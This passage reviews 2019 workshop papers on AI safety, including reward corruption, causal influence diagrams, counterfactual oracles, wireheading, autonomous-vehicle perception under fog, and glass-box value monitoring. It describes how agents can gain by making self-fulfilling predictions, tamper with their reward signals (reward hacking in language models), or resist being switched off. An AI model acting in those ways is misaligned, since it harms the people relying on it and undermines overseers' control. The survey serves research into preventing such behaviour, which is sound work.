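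The assumption fails when true rewards jump, as at the edge of a cliff, where one step separates a good position from a disaster. It also fails if corruption spreads smoothly over a whole region, because no state stands out from its neighbours. A designer can avoid false alarms at the cliff by setting a larger distance there, but this requires knowing roughly where the true reward jumps, and Mancuso and colleagues left learning the distance to future work. Their guarantee of optimal behaviour also requires that at least one optimal route avoid every corrupted state. They called this a very strong assumption, although their agent still succeeded in a second grid that violated it.

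### Drawing an agent's incentives

Researchers had proposed many designs for safe AGI, each in its own vocabulary. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redraws the main ones in a common notation so that people can compare them. In the diagrams, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for what the agent is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

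Take a system that predicts share prices and earns a reward for accuracy. Its diagram reads as follows:

1. A dotted arrow runs from the question to a square, the system's answer. The system sees the question before it answers.
2. A solid arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because traders read the prediction and act on it.
3. Arrows run from the answer and the state of the world to a diamond, the reward, which depends on whether the two match.
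4. One path from the square to the diamond therefore passes through the world. The system can earn more by changing the price as well as by predicting it.

If enough people trust an AI system, its prediction that a company's shares will soon be worthless could bankrupt the company and so come true. One proposed remedy is a "counterfactual oracle", whose reward depends on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. In the oracle's diagram, the answer still affects the real world, but the real world no longer affects the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

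The diagrams also show differences between similar designs. In reward modelling, an agent learns from human feedback what to maximise, so people's preferences affect the reward through the feedback data. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers preferences by watching a person act, preferences determine the reward directly.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that the notation suits rational agents with clear objectives and largely hides problems such as limited reasoning power or misleading inputs. It later proved hard to use for some safety mechanisms as well. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), the best available diagram of an agent with an added safety layer also fits the same agent without the layer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) reports that methods for making an agent indifferent to certain events,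 such as being switched off, were much harder to draw than expected, and uses pairs of diagrams for some agents.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used similar diagrams in their poster, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, to classify wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that produces its reward instead of doing its task. They found six targets: the reward signal and the function that computes it, the observations and the function that produces them, and the beliefs and the rule that updates them. They simulated the first four, and agents that planned far enough ahead wireheaded. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking with its own remedy, which is to build systems that can't gain control of their reward signals.

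### Clinical trials, commitments and copied policies

An adaptive clinical trial assigns more patients to a treatment as evidence for it grows. But a treatment with a good average result can still fail many patients. In *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting*, Aboutalebi, Precup and Schuster (2019) therefore let doctors choose their own measure of success, such as the average response minus a penalty for variation. They proved that, for a broad class of such measures, the total loss from trying inferior treatments grows only logarithmically with the length of the trial.

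Qi Zhang and two colleagues presented a poster on commitments in which one agent promises, with a stated probability, to keep something true that another agent relies on. In a follow-up, *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh found that such promises are harder to use well than promises to bring something about, because the agent relying on them has more trouble modelling what the other will do.

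Vahid Behzadan and William Hsu presented two posters on the security of learned policies, the rules by which trained agents choose their actions. One was about how an attacker could exploit an imitation of a policy, and the other about watermarks that help owners recognise their own policies. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) extends watermarking to robots that the owner can observe only from a distance.

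## Papers on engineered systems, human values and bias

The other 11 papers dealt mostly with cars, medical data and software that makes decisions about people. Most sought either evidence that would justify using a system or a checkable statement of what it should do. Few proposed new learning methods.

### Safety cases for machines that learn

McDermid, Jia and Habli's invited paper proposed a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. Engineers usually set out the evidence and argument for a system's safety in a safety case. They write most of it in advance, based on how they expect the system and the people around it to behave. McDermid and colleagues wanted engineers to keep updating the case once the system was in use, partly by applying machine learning to data from its operation.

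An engineer who has to show that a delivery robot won't run into people can test the brakes easily, by specifying a stopping distance and measuring it on wet and dry floors. The camera system is harder to test because it is learned. Nobody can specify it in full, and the engineer can't break "detect every person" into smaller requirements and test them one by one. Retraining can also change how the system handles images it used to get right, which makes earlier test results less useful.

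Data from daily use could fill part of this gap. If the robot often makes emergency stops beside a glass door in the late afternoon, an algorithm could find the pattern in its logs. The engineer could then add the hazard to the safety case and lower the speed limit there. But serious accidents are rare, so evidence about them builds up slowly. Even after 1,000 hours without a collision, the true rate could be as high as three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The engineer also needs some reason to trust the algorithm.

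McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues later concluded in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need extra methods, especially where perception and decisions are learned. McDermid and Habli also helped to write York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues published it in July 2022, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated it in 2026. The guidance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer asks for it.

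### Cars in fog

The vehicle session was largely about perception. Ozdag, Raj and colleagues, in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, tested Inception, a widely used image classifier, on street scenes with artificial fog. They used pairs of photographs from two cameras side by side. Nearby objects shift more between the two photographs than distant ones do, and this shift, called disparity, let the team put more fog in front of distant objects:

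foggy pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × brightness of the fog

t = e<sup>−thickness / disparity</sup>

For example, in fog with a thickness of 0.1, a nearby car with a disparity of 0.5 keeps 82% of its original colour, while a distant car with a disparity of 0.05 keeps 14%.

The team tried fog of varying thickness and brightness on each photograph. They kept the version most similar to the original that still changed Inception's label. They listed 62 photographs that Inception had first labelled as a car, a traffic light or a bike. With fog added, Inception labelled some of the cars as fountains or parking meters, and some of the bikes as scuba divers or aircraft carriers.

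The fog was often heavy. Judging by the similarity scores, a typical pixel changed by 9% to 37% of the range from black to white. The team wanted the version closest to the original, but for 42 of the 62 photographs they had to use the brightest fog listed, so weaker fog probably left many labels unchanged.

Ozdag and colleagues gave no overall error rate, so an engineer can't tell from their results how often fog would cause a mistake. Inception also gives each scene a single label, though a scene may contain several kinds of object. It relabelled one traffic-light photograph as a minivan, but the photograph may also have shown a minivan. The team planned to test systems designed for driving next, and Ozdag continued the work in a 2020 dissertation.

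*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019) offered a way to measure how often such mistakes happen. It tested classifiers on common kinds of image damage rather than worst-case damage, and found almost no improvement in relative robustness from AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, to the later ResNet networks.

Maximilian Henne and two colleagues looked at ways to measure the uncertainty of learned perception and use it to manage safety while a car is driving. For example, a car that can't see well in fog could still be safe if it slowed down. This depends on the uncertainty estimate being right in the conditions where perception fails, because the car won't slow down if its classifier is wrong but confident.

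Perception errors also differ in how much they matter. Mistaking a parked car for a parking meter may have no consequences, while missing a moving car can kill somebody. Lukas Heinzmann and four colleagues proposed a framework for identifying and assessing safety violations in autonomous driving. In a poster, Franz Wotawa argued for testing AI systems as a whole. Tests of the camera software alone would not show that a radar might stop the car when the camera misses an obstacle, or that the brakes might respond too late even when the camera works perfectly.

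Whole-system tests on real roads are slow and dangerous, so engineers run many of them in simulation. According to *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), simulated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat than real ones and can be as effective. However, they only cover conditions, such as fog, that someone has thought to simulate.

### The glass box

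People disagree about what counts as a fair decision when software decides who gets a loan. *The Glass Box Approach*, by Andrea Aler Tubella and Virginia Dignum, covered how to check whether such a system adheres to a value in a given context. It gave a formal logic for a method that Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Governance by Glass-Box* at the main conference the same week.

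The method begins with an interpretation stage, in which the people responsible for a system choose a value, such as fairness, and translate it into norms, which are concrete rules for respecting it. They then turn each norm into requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, a monitor checks the inputs and outputs against these requirements. The monitor never has to examine the model, so the model can be a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, and it can be a trade secret.

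Aler Tubella and colleagues used the example of a bank that decides on mortgages with AI. They offered these norms as illustrations and did not claim that they were the best ones:

| Value | Norm | What a monitor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness between bank and customer | Grant the mortgage if it is below 70% of what the bank could get by selling the property | Refusals of mortgages below the limit |
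| Fairness between bank and customer | Grant the mortgage if repayments are below 30% of the customer's expected income | Refusals of customers below the limit |
| Fairness between customers | Give the same decision to people in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000 | Each decision against decisions about similar customers |
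| Privacy | Use only the personal information that the tax agency already has | Any other information in the input |

The logic expresses each translation as a statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, using only tax information counts as respecting privacy in the context of a mortgage application, from the customer's point of view. A different country or bank could use a different X for the same Y. Because the context is part of the statement, a monitor can check one system against several interpretations and report which ones it satisfies. Theodorou (2022) states in *Responsible AI with Black, White, and Glass Boxes* that the logic allows a computer to run these checks in reasonable time.

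Some norms are much easier to check than others. A monitor can check whether the bank has broken the 30% rule from a single application, but it needs records of many applications to check whether similar customers get similar decisions, and comparing each new decision with every earlier one soon becomes slow. Limits can also stop making sense when circumstances change. Aler Tubella and colleagues considered capping the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, which would force the bank to lend without interest if the central bank's rate fell to zero.

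The result also depends on seemingly minor details of interpretation. Suppose a couple earn $4,000 a month and would repay $1,100, or 27.5% of their income. But they are expecting a baby and plan to work part-time, which will cut their income to $3,000 and raise the share to 37%. If "expected income" means next month's income, the 30% rule requires the bank to grant the mortgage. If it means income over the next ten years, the bank may refuse, but the privacy norm stops it from asking about the baby. A ten-year measure would also favour people with permanent jobs. The monitor can enforce either version, but it can't determine which is fairer.

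Theodorou gave a similar example for recruitment. The monitor checks that the applicant's gender is not in the input, and that over every N decisions women and men get the job at the same rate. It can block a decision that fails or flag it for a person to review. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A system that hires all the qualified applicants and no one else fails the equal-rate test, because it hires 40% of the men and 20% of the women. It would pass a test of equal odds, which compares qualified women with qualified men and unqualified women with unqualified men. Equal rates and equal odds are both established interpretations of equal opportunity.

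The glass box is useful because it forces somebody to write these choices down, where a customer or regulator can object to them. It is weaker as a guarantee of ethical behaviour, since a bank can choose norms that it already meets. *Beyond the Digital Judge* objects to automated compliance checks in general, on the grounds that breaking a rule is sometimes right. A system that doesn't represent the reasons for a breach will treat all breaches alike. Flagging a decision for a person would help if that person has time to think about it.

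Aler Tubella and colleagues left technical implementations to later work. A student thesis, *Auditing the Moral Bounds of AI Systems*, implemented the observation stage. Umeå University's *AI Glass Box* project on monitoring inputs and outputs ran until the end of 2024. The interpretation stage has been harder to turn into routine engineering. *Supporting Value-Aware Software Engineering Through Traceability and Value Tactics* (2025) still found no mature approach to treating human values as a main concern in software engineering, partly because the meaning of these values is often vague.

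*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes a different "Glassbox", which adds an explicit layer of probabilistic reasoning to a language model. This design faces the same problem of who specifies the layer and with what authority. The paper also warns that people may trust a structured, auditable record more than a chatbot's bare answer, so a mistake in the specification could do more harm. The same could happen with a mortgage system that passes every check in a badly chosen glass box.

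Bias can also enter through the data, before any monitor checks a decision. Ramya Srinivasan and Ajay Chander looked for bias using topological data analysis, which studies the overall shape of a dataset, such as its clusters and gaps. This can reveal patterns that are hard to see when comparing one variable at a time.

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, Carly Eckert and Ankur Teredesai examined imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates. If software uses an estimated blood pressure to explain a patient's risk score, a doctor may act on an incorrect value.

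### Measuring preferences and moral judgements

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable wanted to measure how far a person's preferences are from an ethical standard, whereas a glass box consists of rules that a decision either meets or breaks. They wrote both the preferences and the standard as CP-nets, a compact notation for conditional preferences such as "if we have fish, I prefer white wine". Each CP-net implies an ordering of the possible outcomes, and the distance between two CP-nets depends on how many pairs of outcomes they order differently.

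Suppose the ethical ordering of three options is B, A, C. Someone who prefers the order A, B, C disagrees with it on one of the three pairs, while someone who prefers C, B, A disagrees on two. A system could follow the first person's preferences and look for a compromise with the second.

Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes and more than half a million pairs of outcomes, so Loreggia and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the distance quickly. The estimate could be wrong near the limit the designers set. Simply counting pairs also gives a disagreement about wine the same weight as one about whom to injure.

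Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argued that many proposed measures of value leave out too much. They relied on the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Under this law, a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the disturbances it faces. If a utility function, which scores how good something is, omits a feature that affects people's moral judgements, an attacker can construct a case that differs only in that feature, and the function will score it wrongly.

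A classical utilitarian function, U(s′), scores only the resulting state s′. Suppose the delivery robot breaks a vase while swerving to avoid a child, and another robot breaks one to save two seconds. If both hallways end up in the same state, U(s′) scores the robots equally, though most people would judge them differently. Aliman and Kester proposed U<sub>x</sub>(s, a, s′), which also depends on the starting state s, the action a, and the person x who is judging. They based this on psychological research suggesting that people judge an act by whether they perceive an agent intentionally harming somebody vulnerable, and on neuroscience suggesting that feelings play a part in every moral judgement.

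To combine many people's judgements, each person divides a total weight of 1 among measurable factors and chooses a function that turns each factor into a score. The system then adds everything up:

U<sub>total</sub> = Σ<sub>people</sub> Σ<sub>factors</sub> weight × score

For example, suppose a careful route scores 1 for safety and 0.5 for speed, while a fast route scores 0.5 and 1. Ana gives safety a weight of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.3, and both give the rest to speed. The careful route gets 0.9 from Ana and 0.65 from Ben, a total of 1.55. The fast route gets 0.6 and 0.85, a total of 1.45, so the robot takes the careful route.

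Ana and Ben don't have to agree on the weights, but they must agree on which factors to include, on adding the scores together, and on how to tell whether the result is working. Those are among the oldest disagreements in ethics. The formula would also let a large group with mild preferences outvote a small group that stands to suffer badly, unless the law or some other constraint prevented it. Aliman and Kester left experiments to future work. In *CAVA*, a more recent method by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, including Theodorou, an agent handles conflicting values through arguments that depend on the context.

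### An experiment with driving dilemmas

Aliman and Kester suggested testing ethical functions by letting people experience simulated events, perhaps in virtual reality, and measuring how pleasant or unpleasant they find them. Wilson and Theodorou (2019) had already tried something similar in *Slam the Brakes*. Their participants sat as passengers in a virtual car that had to hit one of two pedestrians and chose between them by occupation, body size and gender. Each participant went through ten such crashes.

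Some participants were told beforehand that a person was driving. Others were told that the car drove itself, and some of these were also told after each crash which characteristics had decided the choice. In fact, the software made the choice in every case. The groups in the reported comparisons had only 15 to 18 people each.

Participants rated the supposed human driver most humanlike, at an average of 3.2, compared with 2.1 for the car that gave no explanation and 1.5 for the car that gave one. Explanations also lowered the car's average rating for consciousness from 2.75 to 1.33. Many participants were upset that the car had based its choice on social characteristics at all.

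The findings on responsibility are harder to interpret. According to Theodorou's slides, participants found the human driver more morally culpable than either car, yet blamed the self-explaining car the most. The human driver's average culpability score is 3.37 in one comparison and 2.07 in another, with no explanation for the difference. The groups were too small and the figures too inconsistent to show whether transparency makes people blame a machine more or less.

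The distress is more informative, because it conflicts with earlier research. The Moral Machine, a large online survey, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, and many respondents favoured some kinds of people over others. *Perceptions of Moral Dilemmas in a Virtual Reality Car Simulation*, a 2018 report by Wilson, Bryson and Theodorou on the same virtual-reality simulation, found that most participants would rather the car chose at random. The researchers thought that virtual reality had brought out a more emotional response than a questionnaire does, and advised companies not to take crowdsourced preferences at face value. This is a problem for any method that starts by asking people what they value, since their answers may depend on how they are asked.

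Researchers have since paid more attention to ordinary driving, where moral choices arise far more often than in unavoidable crashes. In a 2025 NC State study, people judged everyday traffic decisions by the driver's character, the action and its consequences, and these factors affected one another. That supports Aliman and Kester's view that the outcome alone is not enough. The study found no sign that people with utilitarian leanings weighed these factors differently from people who cared more about duties or virtues.
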